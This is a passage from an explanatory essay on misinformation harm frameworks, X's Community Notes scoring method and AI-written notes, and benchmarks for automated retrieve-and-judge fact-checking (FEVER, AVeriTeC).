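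The framework describes potential harm in the same way for levels 3, 4 and 5, so users have to tell those levels apart by reach, behaviour and workload. These criteria work better for a sudden crisis than for slow effects. Full Fact put the false claims about the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris at level 3, partly because it expected the surge in claims to fade quickly. Later that year, a man started a fire at a mosque and shot two Muslim men, and told investigators the attack was revenge for Notre-Dame.

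The two approaches also define harm differently. In the glossary to Full Fact's *How the Framework was created*, harm includes reduced trust in institutions. Cunliffe-Jones treats lost trust as a tiny effect of any substantive falsehood and requires evidence of a more specific injury before calling a claim harmful.

### Looking beyond single claims

In an interview with Sehat and colleagues, one fact-checker described a doctored picture of the boxer Mike Tyson in an anti-vaccination T-shirt. The picture was a joke on its own, but it also supported a larger story that famous people oppose vaccines. Claire Wardle makes a similar argument in a 2023 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, which explains why Wardle no longer finds the labels "misinformation", "disinformation" and "malinformation" useful.

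Wardle describes "Lynda", a fictional person based on many real ones, who sincerely believes that vaccines are dangerous. She reads new studies, watches regulatory hearings, and shares accurate extracts, such as a scientist's admission that more research is needed. She is careful with facts, so she doesn't fit the usual picture of someone who spreads misinformation, and she isn't spreading disinformation because she doesn't intend harm. But the extracts support false stories, such as the claim that governments use vaccines to control the population. Wardle compares posts to drops of water that together wear a groove in a stone, though each drop alone does nothing to it.

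Looking only for false claims can also hide what people care about. In 2020 Wardle's team collected 20 million social media posts that discussed COVID-19 vaccines, without selecting for misinformation. The most common theme was liberty, and people discussed whether vaccination would be compulsory more often than whether the vaccines were safe. Correcting a false claim about side effects doesn't address an objection to compulsory vaccination.

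Wardle makes a good case for studying more than individual posts, but truth still matters. Lynda's extracts are a problem because the story they support is false. If the vaccine were dangerous, the same extracts would be a useful warning. The essay also doesn't measure how much a story changes people's behaviour, so it doesn't show how much harm the posts do together.

*Disagreement as a way to study misinformation and its effects* goes further and proposes measuring conflict between people's attitudes instead of counting false claims. The paper argues that misinformation is only one cause of problems such as polarisation and vaccine hesitancy, so correcting it has a limited effect on them. Deciding what is misleading also requires subjective judgement, which makes researchers take sides in the debates they study. There is also no reliable way to track the total amount of misinformation over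 time.

Disagreement is easier to measure automatically. The paper used a word list to score negative sentiment in letters to *The New York Times* from 1950 to 2022, and found that disagreement had risen since 2006. The scores correlated with an earlier study's hand-labelled counts of letters that engaged with conspiracy theories. But the paper calls this evidence preliminary, because there was no independent measure of the effects. Negative words may also reflect a war or a recession rather than a dispute.

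The paper argues that disagreement is necessary for the effects people blame on misinformation. This is plausible for polarisation, but false information can also hurt people when no one disagrees. For example, a chatbot that tells a thousand foragers that a poisonous mushroom is safe could kill some of them.

### Misinformation among the harms of language models

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by DeepMind researchers, lists 21 risks in six groups. It puts false and misleading output under "misinformation harms", deliberate disinformation campaigns under "malicious uses", and leaks of true but sensitive facts under "information hazards". Cunliffe-Jones's model leaves out such leaks, because an accurate claim in context can't cause harm "as misinformation", however badly someone uses it.

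Weidinger and colleagues say that false output can be harmless, and that a more accurate model can be more dangerous. They suggest that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it more. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a question. If 10 of them act on the less accurate model's answers without checking, about 5 act on a mistake. If 900 do so with the more accurate model, about 9 act on a mistake, even though the error rate is 50 times lower. If only 400 did so, about 4 would act on a mistake. The outcome therefore depends on how much people's trust increases, which a test of accuracy alone can't measure.

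This argument was about what might happen, and there was little evidence that anyone had been injured. Weidinger and colleagues illustrate medical harm with a test in which a chatbot based on GPT-3 told a fictitious patient to commit suicide. The test showed that the system could produce dangerous advice, but no real patient received it.

An invented example in the same paper shows why checking the literal words may not be enough. A user with a sudden headache, nausea and double vision asks whether their health is at risk, and the model replies that they are probably just hungover. The symptoms could be signs of an aneurysm, which needs emergency treatment. Even if a hangover were the most likely cause, the answer would leave the user with the false and dangerous belief that they don't need help.

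### Which errors matter

Cunliffe-Jones's model starts with a question about truth, but the answer depends on what an audience would understand. The plane crash example suggests that truth itself still doesn't depend on effects. If a report calls an Airbus a Boeing, the aircraft's records show that the report is wrong, whatever its readers think. The error is material if it changes readers' understanding of the event in a way that matters, but even a "narrowly inaccurate" report is inaccurate.

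The same error can also be material to some readers of a report and not to others. The type of plane may be a detail to most of the public but crucial to an airline deciding whether to ground its own Boeings. A fact-checker who calls an error immaterial should say which audience they mean. Otherwise someone at the airline could take "narrowly inaccurate" to mean that the report is safe to rely on.

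To check a misleading statement, a fact-checker also has to identify what readers would conclude from it. The shop that advertised its 40% rise in March sales said nothing false, but February had been so bad that sales were still less than half their January level. If readers conclude that business is better than it was in January, a fact-checker can treat that conclusion as a separate claim and refute it from the shop's accounts. The fact-checker needs evidence about readers to know whether they would draw that conclusion, but not to know whether it is true. When checkers who keep harm out of their verdicts label a claim "cherry-picked" or "mostly true", they are already judging what readers would conclude from it.

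The model's first question therefore makes materiality depend on an audience, while truth still depends on the facts. The question doesn't yet involve harm, since people can badly misunderstand something without anyone getting hurt. But a fact-checker's bias can affect the judgment of materiality. Suppose an opposition politician says that the government cut library funding by 8%, and the real figure is 6%. A supporter could call the error immaterial because voters correctly understand that funding fell. An opponent could reply that the politician exaggerated the cut by a third. Both accept the same figures, so more evidence about the budget won't settle their argument. The fact-checker can at least publish the correct figure and explain why they called the error material or immaterial, so that readers who disagree still know what the cut was.

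## The case for letting people who disagree decide

Supporters of a third position think a platform should show a correction when people with opposing views both find it helpful, instead of having experts or machines decide what is true. The main example is Community Notes, on the social media platform X. Users write short notes on posts they consider misleading, other users rate the notes, and X displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The post stays up, and nobody at X or a fact-checking organisation has to declare it false.

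### Why leave the decision to users

Twitter, now X, began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) explain in *Birdwatch* that the company turned to its users because a limited number of experts can't keep pace with many misleading claims spreading at once, and because many readers distrust the experts. In one survey they cite, about 70% of US Republicans thought fact-checkers would favour one side. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) similarly supports Community Notes as a way to reach people who might dismiss an official correction or never see it.

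Another argument is political: a government or company could abuse the power to issue official verdicts. Evans and colleagues feared this when they proposed a body to evaluate AI statements. In *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society*, Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez (2026) observe that populist movements and advocates of unrestricted speech now describe fact-checkers as censors. Wojcik and colleagues wanted a method that didn't rely on "a single source of truth".

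An ordinary vote wouldn't solve the problem, because the larger or better organised side would win it. Birdwatch at first recommended a note if 84% of its ratings were helpful, and outside researchers warned that a coordinated group could exploit this. The company therefore replaced that rule with a method based on who agrees as well as how many.

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop using independent fact-checkers in the United States and adopt notes like X's. According to PBS, Meta said that expert fact-checkers had their own biases and that too much content ended up being fact-checked. Mündges (2026), in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*, reports that 900 notes became visible in the new system's first six months in the US, while Meta put fact-checking labels on about 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union over a similar period. Mündges was arguing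 for fact-checkers, and the comparison favors them because one fact-check can lead to labels on many posts. But Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, also found a large gap when looking at individual posts, with notes on Instagram covering just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

### How X scores a note

Raters call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X records these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0. A program then looks for numbers that predict the ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the formula for the rating that user u will give note n:

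predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general mean, which reflects how favourably people rate notes overall.
- i_u is the rater term, which is higher for people who rate most notes generously.
- i_n is the note term, which reflects how helpful people find this note after the program has accounted for everything else.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product raises the prediction if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs.

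The program works from a table of ratings covering about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, without any information about the raters' politics. Most of the table is empty because nobody rates more than a small share of the notes. If one group keeps liking notes that another group dislikes, the program can predict their ratings better by giving the groups opposite viewpoint factors. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, say that on X these factors align closely with politics, with negative values for left-leaning raters and positive for right-leaning ones.

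X uses the note term as the note's score. It displays a note only if the score is at least 0.40, the note factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note meets some other conditions, such as a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings. X classes a note as not helpful if its score is below −0.08, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Notes with scores between these two cut-offs are classed as "needs more ratings". X recalculates the scores every hour, and a note's status can change for two weeks after someone writes it.

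Two invented notes with 40 ratings each illustrate why the note term reflects agreement between opposing sides. For both notes, the general mean is 0.3, every rater term is 0, and the viewpoint factor is −1 for left-wing raters and +1 for right-wing raters.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who found it helpful | 16 of 20 | 32 of 32 |
| Right-wing raters who found it helpful | 16 of 20 | 0 of 8 |
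| Share of all ratings that were helpful | 80% | 80% |
| Note factor that fits best | 0 | −0.5 |
| Note term that fits best | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Note term after the penalty described below | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Result | Displayed | Not displayed |

An ordinary vote would treat the notes alike. For Note A, each side's average rating is 0.8, so viewpoint explains nothing and the note term has to make up the whole difference between 0.8 and the general mean of 0.3. For Note B, the program needs a prediction of 1 for left-wing raters and 0 for right-wing raters:

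0.3 + i_n − f_n = 1
0.3 + i_n + f_n = 0

Adding the equations gives i_n = 0.2, and f_n is then −0.5. The viewpoint factors account for the split between the two sides, leaving only 0.2 for the note term. Another hundred enthusiastic left-wing raters would raise the share of helpful ratings without changing the solution.

### Why a note needs many ratings

A few early ratings could give a note a high score by chance. To prevent this, the program has to balance accurate predictions against a penalty for large values. It minimises

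Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

over all the notes and raters. The penalty on the note term is five times as heavy as the one on the viewpoint factors, so where either could explain a rating, the program prefers viewpoint.

Each new rating adds to the evidence for a high note term, but the penalty weight stays the same. Laprevotte calculates that the effect is like starting every note with about nine ratings that show no helpfulness at all. If k is the number of ratings and r̄ is the average part of a rating that the general mean, rater terms and viewpoint factors don't explain, then

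i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

Note A has an r̄ of 0.5. With 20 ratings, its note term would be 0.35, and X wouldn't display it. With 36 ratings in the same proportions, it would reach the 0.40 needed for display. A note that everyone on both sides found helpful would have an r̄ of 0.7 and need only 12 ratings.

Oddly, the rule also means that a helpful rating can lower a note's score. Suppose that after Note A's 40 ratings, someone who calls nearly everything helpful also rates it helpful. If this person's rater term is 0.35, the program predicts a rating of 0.65 before taking the note into account, so only the remaining 0.35 counts as evidence that the note is good. That is less than the note's current score of 0.41, so the new rating slightly lowers it.

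Many well-liked notes never get enough ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met every condition in the main scoring method except the required note term of 0.40. About a third of them, 178,783, would eventually have reached it if further ratings had resembled the ones they already had. Among the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 68.8% received no more ratings from established contributors after three days. X displays only about 9% of all notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared.

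Some researchers have proposed changes to speed this up. Laprevotte proposes displaying a note if its ratings are stronger on eight measures than those of several notes that X has already displayed. In a test on past data, this rule would have displayed 35,945 more notes. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) object that the current method gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for viewpoint. They propose also accounting for how good each rater is.

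### Notes written by AI

Since July 2025, X has let people submit notes written by AI, which human raters judge as they do other notes. Li and Bakker tested an AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For posts that users had flagged as possibly misleading, they used Grok to search the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini to decide whether the post needed a note and, if so, write it. GPT-5-mini wrote no note for 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and for 6.9% because it had too little evidence.

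The AI writer produced 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. Raters could tell which notes were AI-written because X labelled them. The table shows the average ratings estimated from the researchers' statistical model, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
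| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.012 |

Li and Bakker conclude that people across the political spectrum rated the AI notes more favourably than the human ones. All three groups did so on average, but the difference among right-leaning raters is tiny. When their model treats viewpoint as a continuous scale, the AI notes' advantage disappears at a viewpoint factor of about 0.55, and raters further to the right prefer the human notes.

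X nevertheless displayed a smaller share of the AI notes, 13.07% compared with 18.02% of the human ones. These figures are hard to compare because the AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI ones. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22. Under the scoring formula, a note as well liked as Note A would have a note term of 0.43 with 51 ratings and 0.36 with 22, so X would display it only in the first case.

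To reduce this problem, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a given post. The AI notes then scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18. On these scores, 2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human notes would qualify for display, but with so few ratings left, this difference wasn't statistically significant. The preference for AI notes was also mild. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54.4% of the rest.

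None of these figures measures the notes' accuracy. Raters can add tags to explain a rating, and they praised the AI notes' sources more often and called the AI notes argumentative or biased less often. But critical raters tagged 24.0% of the AI notes and 22.6% of the human notes as incorrect, not a significant difference. They were more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed (36.6% versus 25.7%), often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

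Across the whole platform, AI notes have done better than human ones. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a 2026 study by an American think tank, found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. The comparison isn't quite fair, because 17.6% of the human notes said that a post was *not* misleading, and X never displays such notes. Leaving them out raises the human figure only to about 10.8%.

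AI's share of the notes has grown quickly. R Street found that AI wrote 0.2% of new notes in September 2025 and 12.7% in March 2026. The news site Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. Indicator described the people behind AI notes as a small group of hobbyists and researchers, but in October DiResta reported that X itself ran the six AI writers that then dominated the system.

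This weakens the claim that users are in charge but doesn't refute it. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes X's AI writing system and stresses that human raters still decide which notes appear. Raters can reject a bad note, and people can still write their own. But if X's software writes most of the notes, X has a large influence over which posts get corrected and how.

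X has also tried combining human and AI writers in Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts a note and revises it after users suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions written by early May. The notes improved most when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. But X displayed them less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them.

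### True posts that people doubt

X users can also ask Grok publicly whether a post is true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examines 29,294 posts that users asked about in January and February 2026, excluding replies and deleted posts. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of them and judged 51.4% of those true. Only 3.3% of all the posts had a displayed note when Wack and Warren checked. The figure was 7.0% for posts Grok judged false and 1.6% for those it judged true.

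The low figure for true posts is partly a result of X's rules. Contributors can write a note saying that a post is not misleading, and other users can rate it, but X's scoring code blocks it from appearing, however high its ratings. Contributors had written 2,981 such notes on the posts in the study. Raters marked these notes helpful in 60.6% of ratings, compared with 50.0% for notes calling a post misleading, so the rule was hiding notes that people wanted to see. According to X's documentation, the company plans to let confirming notes qualify for display eventually, but AI writers can't submit them.

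The 51.4% figure is based on Grok's answers, which may be wrong. Wack and Warren asked a model from another company, Perplexity, to judge a sample of the posts, and it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, but two models can make the same mistake. In an earlier study, Grok's agreement with professional fact-checkers was considerably lower. Even if 40% of the posts were true, people would still have doubted a lot of accurate information that Community Notes couldn't confirm.

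Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025 and found that Grok and Community Notes mostly dealt with different posts. They overlapped mainly on posts that many people had seen. Grok is also much faster. In Wack and Warren's data, it typically answered within a minute, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request. But few people other than the person who asked see Grok's answer, and nobody has to agree with it before it appears.

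A post with no visible note could therefore be true, or false but overlooked. It could also have an accurate note that is not shown because it needs more ratings or because one side rejects it. Readers who take a missing note as a sign that a post is reliable will often be mistaken.

### When agreement is a guide to truth

Raters decide whether a note is helpful, which isn't the same as deciding whether it is true. They may also consider how polite it is, how well it uses sources and whether the post needed a correction. Wojcik and colleagues wanted notes to be both "objectively informative", meaning that they improved readers' understanding of a post's claims, and judged helpful by a broad range of people. They recognised from the start that people might reject a well-sourced note because it sounded combative, or accept a misleading one because it matched what they already believed.

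Still, agreement can be good evidence of truth when the people a note embarrasses can check it. Suppose a politician says that burglaries have doubled, and a note links to police figures showing a rise of 5%. The politician's supporters have a reason to look for a mistake in the note, and they can check it by opening the link. If many of them still call the note helpful, they probably found no mistake. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate. Raters disagree politically about these vaccines but can find plenty of good sources on them.

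Agreement is weaker evidence when both sides share a false belief. Left-wing and right-wing raters could both approve of a note that recommends a popular but useless treatment for jellyfish stings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that the method places people on a single scale of viewpoints. That scale mostly follows politics, so agreement across it shows little about a technical question that few raters can answer and that doesn't divide them politically.

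The opposite problem arises when one side refuses to accept a fact. Suppose a note correctly says that an election count was accurate, and everyone on the left rates it helpful but only 20% of people on the right do. With the same general mean as in the worked example, its note term would be (1 + 0.2) / 2 − 0.3, or 0.30, before the penalty. More ratings in the same proportions would not get it displayed. R Street describes another filter that holds back notes whose early support comes mostly from one side, even if most of the ratings are positive. The method is therefore least able to correct falsehoods that one side strongly believes, including some that could do serious damage.

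Raters can also respond to style or act in bad faith. *Truth with a Twist* (Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva, 2026) found that notes with more persuasive language got slightly higher ratings, although raters did mark down some manipulative techniques. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated minority of 5 to 20% of raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. Requiring agreement gives such a group a way to block true notes, though it also makes it difficult for one side to push through false ones.

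The evidence is therefore more encouraging for displayed notes than for the system as a whole. A displayed note is probably accurate if it concerns a contested claim that ordinary people can check. But the 98% figure comes from notes on one subject, and it doesn't measure how many accurate notes X never displayed.

### Comparison with professional fact-checkers

Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026), in *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, reviewed 21 studies published between 2022 and 2025. They rated professional and community-based fact-checking as low, moderate or high on trust, scalability (how much content a system can handle and how many people it can reach) and impact on beliefs and behaviour. Scalability was low to moderate for professional fact-checking and high for community systems, and impact was moderate for both. The researchers say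 that people generally trust professionals more, but they rated both approaches "moderate" for trust overall, so the difference can't be large.

The high scalability rating mostly reflects how quickly users can write notes. Brandtzaeg and colleagues point out that many of those notes never appear, or appear only after the post has spread. Stremlau and colleagues describe interviews in which professional fact-checkers also complained that notes take too long to publish. The ratings are rough, since three researchers settled them by discussion and didn't measure how often they had agreed beforehand. Thirteen of the 21 studies were about Birdwatch or Community Notes, so the review offers less evidence about other platforms. It also doesn't compare how often professionals and communities were right.

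Brandtzaeg and colleagues recommend that users find and annotate misleading posts and that professionals review those that reach many people or could do serious harm. This would help with cases like the election note, where one side blocks an accurate correction. But it would restore some of the authority that supporters of Community Notes wanted to take from experts, and people who distrust fact-checkers would probably object.

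Community Notes depends partly on professionals. R Street found that AI writers often cite news agencies and fact-checking organisations such as Reuters, AFP Fact Check, Snopes and PolitiFact. In Li and Bakker's test, 3.9% of the AI notes cited Snopes, compared with 0.7% of the human ones. Raters can decide which correction to display without an expert's approval, but if fact-checking organisations keep closing, the people and programs writing notes will have fewer investigations to cite.

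## Can a machine find the evidence and read it correctly?

Judging truth separately from harm is only useful if a checker can find the relevant evidence and read it correctly. People who choose which claims to check by their potential harm need this too, because they still want accurate verdicts. Most automatic checkers use a retrieve-and-judge method, in which software searches for passages relevant to a claim and a language model reads them and gives a verdict. Either step can fail, and a wrong verdict doesn't show which one did.

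### One claim from search to verdict

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* illustrates such a system with an invented claim, "The founder of Acme was born in France". Checking it takes three passages, which say that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France. No single passage is enough to check the claim, and the one about Alder shares no important word with it except "France".

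The system first needs a query. The simplest choice is the claim itself. Other systems use a language model to write questions, such as "Who founded Acme?" If the answer is Mira, a system that searches in rounds can use her name in its next query, to find where she was born. A system that writes all its questions in advance can't do this, because it writes them before the search has turned up her name.

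The system then runs two kinds of search. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query, with an adjustment for length. Embedding search turns the query and every passage into lists of numbers (768 of them in this system), which a trained model makes similar for texts with similar meanings. It can therefore match "founder" with "the woman who started the company". To combine the two rankings, the system gives each passage d a reciprocal-rank score:

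score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + r_L(d))

Here r_L(d) is the passage's position in list L, with first place counted as 0, and the sum covers every list that contains the passage. Suppose the Alder passage comes 13th in the keyword list and 31st in the embedding list. Its score is 1/72 + 1/90, or 0.025. A passage about a different company called Acme might come first in the keyword list and be missing from the other, which gives it 1/60, or 0.017. The Alder passage ranks higher because both searches found it. The formula uses only positions, so the two searches' own scores don't have to be comparable.

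Up to 40 passages go to a reranker, a model that reads the claim together with each passage and scores the passage's relevance. The system gives the judge at most eight passages, totaling no more than 16,000 characters. The Alder passage could be dropped at this point, since it looks irrelevant to anyone who doesn't know where Mira was born.

The judge, another language model, returns a verdict, a short explanation, and a note on whether each passage supports or refutes the claim. A program then applies the strict tests described earlier, which can change the verdict to "not enough information". One test requires a single passage that clearly backs the verdict. This works badly for the Acme claim, because each passage supports only part of it. If the judge marked all three as partial support, the program would overturn a correct verdict. That happened to two real claims in the study, each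 of which needed two passages.

### From Wikipedia claims to real ones

Much of the research on this method began with *FEVER* (2018), a dataset by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues. Annotators wrote claims based on Wikipedia and marked the sentences that supported or refuted them, so researchers could test whether a system found the right evidence and whether it judged the claim correctly. But nobody had made these claims in public life, and Wikipedia was the only source.

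The *AVeriTeC* dataset replaced them in 2023 with 4,568 real claims and evidence from the web. Annotators wrote the evidence for each claim as questions and answers. For example, in 2020 the US congressman Morgan Griffith said that the United States had reduced its greenhouse emissions in previous years. According to the answers, emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The claim is labelled "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". To check that the answers were sufficient, a second annotator gave a verdict based only on them. If the two verdicts differed, another pair of annotators repeated the process, and the researchers dropped the claim if that pair disagreed too.

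A system could guess the right verdict without finding any evidence, especially since most of the claims are false. The AVeriTeC score therefore counts a correct verdict only if the evidence is good enough. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, used it to rank the systems in a contest. Their program pairs the system's questions and answers with the annotators' in whichever way gives the highest total similarity, then computes

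evidence score = total similarity of the pairs / number of reference pairs

A claim gets one point if the evidence score is at least 0.25 and the verdict is right, and otherwise zero. Suppose a system's answers to the first two emissions questions have similarities of 0.5 and 0.4 to the reference answers, and it finds nothing for the third. Its evidence score is 0.9 / 3, or 0.30, so a correct verdict would receive one point. With similarities of 0.4 and 0.3, the score would be 0.23, and the same verdict would receive zero. The final result is the average number of points per claim.

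### Three contests with different rules

In the 2024 contest, the winning system, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 63%, and the organisers' own basic system scored 11%. A second contest, described in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025), allowed only open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), partly because fact-checking organisations often can't afford expensive commercial models. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a third contest, which covered claims that combine an image with text.

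| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test claims | About 2,200, text | 1,000, text | 352, image and text |
| Models allowed | Any | Open-weight, on one graphics processor, one minute per claim | Any |
| How the organisers scored evidence | Overlap in wording | A language model compared facts | A language model compared facts and images |
| Minimum evidence score | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Organisers' basic system | 11% | 20.23% | 11.36% |
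| Winner | 63% | 33.17% | 54.55% |

The fall from 63% to 33.17% doesn't mean that checkers got worse, because the two contests measured evidence differently. The first scored evidence by how closely its wording matched the reference answers, and these scores had almost no correlation (0.005) with people's ratings of how well the evidence covered those answers. One set of answers scored high because its wording was similar to the reference, although its numbers contradicted it. In 2025, a language model instead counted how many facts in the reference answers the system's evidence supported, and these scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with people's ratings.

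The ban on commercial models probably explains less of the fall than the new claims and stricter scoring do. When Akhtar and colleagues put GPT-4o into the 2025 winner's system, its score dropped to 26.90%. The winning team had scored 50% with GPT-4o a year earlier. However, the organisers didn't adjust the 2025 system to suit GPT-4o, which may have lowered its score.

The 54.55% in 2026 is also hard to compare. The claims and cut-off were different, and the automatic evidence score agreed poorly with people's ratings of the winning team's evidence (a correlation of 0.06). The team submitted only text, while some of the reference evidence included images. People often thought the text was enough, so the automatic scoring may have been too harsh on the winner.

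The 2025 winner used only the claim as its query, but it searched documents that the organisers had already collected using many queries, including some based on the annotators' questions and answers. The organisers had also added the annotators' own sources. In a small test with 20 claims, searching the web for the claim alone found complete evidence for 6. Questions written by a model found it for 9, questions written by annotators for 16, and the organisers' full set of queries for 19. The winning system would probably have found much less on the open web.

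In all three years the systems did worst on claims with incomplete or conflicting evidence. The 2024 winner scored 73% on refuted claims, but 12% on those labelled "not enough evidence" and 19% on those labelled "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". In 2025 no system scored above 10% on either label, and the 2026 winner scored zero on "not enough evidence". Some teams stopped their systems from giving the rare labels, since a system that favours "refuted" scores well when most claims are false. Such a system would help little with Griffith's claim, where the question is what he left out.

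### Errors when the evidence is easy to find

A contest score combines errors in searching with errors in reading. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* separates them by testing the same claims twice. The researchers took 293 claims from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, and used Qwen 3.5, a fairly small open-weight model, as the judge. In the easy test, the system searched small collections of only the evidence that annotators had chosen. FEVER and FEVER 2.0 each had one collection of about 50 Wikipedia passages, while each AVeriTeC claim had its own collection of one to ten answers.

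Finding the evidence was then almost guaranteed, and a single search gave the judge all of it for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 62 of those 228 claims wrong. In 56 of the 62, the final verdict was wrong even though the judge had complete evidence, and four of the others were technical failures. The most common error, made 34 times, was to answer "not enough information" about a claim that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted. In 33 of those cases, the judge had all the annotators' evidence.

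The judge itself reached no verdict in 15 of the 33 cases. Given a passage that described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction, it did not conclude that the film wasn't horror. It also sometimes failed to divide two numbers to check a percentage. The researchers say that in such cases the judge applied a stricter standard of proof than the annotators did, which isn't always a mistake, since a film can belong to two genres. They used another AI model to help reach this interpretation and didn't validate it independently.

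In the other 18 cases the judge did reach a verdict, but the program's tests overturned it. One claim said that Labor Day was "incapable of" honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions and correctly explained that it refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as the verdict. Because no passage backed this verdict, the program changed it to "not enough information". The same contradiction occurred with five claims, and each time the judge's notes on the passages pointed to the right answer. The notes were enough to correct the verdicts, but the program's rules only allowed it to withdraw them.

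The most damaging test was the extra check for claims about what somebody said. It blocked ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. The program picked claims for this check by looking for words like "said" and "declared", so it included one about when Milwaukee County "had been declared" to have its first coronavirus case. It also mistook "states" for a verb in "35% of revenue goes to states".

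On the 100 AVeriTeC claims, the tests lowered the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. They removed nine correct verdicts and turned three wrong ones into correct abstentions. In six more cases, they replaced a wrong verdict with "not enough information", which was also wrong, so accuracy didn't change. But a wrong "supported" could do more damage than an unnecessary abstention, so someone who wants to limit harm might keep the tests even though they lower the score.

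The researchers also gave the same passages to ten models from eight families. Of the 215 claims labelled supported or refuted, each model's final answer was "not enough information" on between 17 and 82. The larger Qwen models gave this answer more often than the small one. But the researchers hadn't confirmed that the passages contained all the evidence, so some of these answers may have been justified.

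### Errors when the system has to search

In the harder test, the system searched all of Wikipedia, divided into 20.8 million passages, or, for each AVeriTeC claim, a large archive of web pages. The researchers compared a single search with three more elaborate methods. The "gate" method uses a model to judge whether the evidence is sufficient and searches again if it isn't. The "ledger" method writes up to three questions and follows up on those that remain open. In the third method, an agent chooses its own searches and which passages to read. The table gives accuracy in percent.

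| Dataset | Small collection, single search | Full collection, single search | Full, gate | Full, ledger | Full, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2 | 57.0 | 55.9 | 57.0 | 51.6 |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 37.0 | 42.0 |

Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the other methods recovered most of the loss. The agent called a language model 8 to 11 times per claim, compared with about once for a single search. Its gains on two of the datasets were not clearly larger than chance variation. When the researchers ran the single search a second time, its accuracy was 66.0%, 51.6% and 38.0%, which matched the agent on both Wikipedia datasets. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, a single search got 55.7% right and the agent 54.2%. In a rerun designed to reduce random variation, the gate gained between 1 and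 4 points.

More searching also didn't produce better evidence. For FEVER claims, a single search gave the judge a complete set of the annotated sentences in 54 cases, compared with 43 for the agent. The agent had found a complete set in 48 cases but didn't always pass all of it on. These results come from one small model, and a stronger one might plan its searches better.

Accuracy fell for different reasons on different datasets. Of the 128 Wikipedia claims with annotated evidence, the system got 101 right in both tests. Nearly all the loss came from the 65 claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information", where the system went from 49 correct answers to 14. The small collections had nothing about the subject of 39 of these claims, so it was easy to abstain. With all of Wikipedia available, the judge found related passages and usually decided they supported or refuted the claim.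 The researchers didn't check these verdicts, and some may be right where the annotators missed something.

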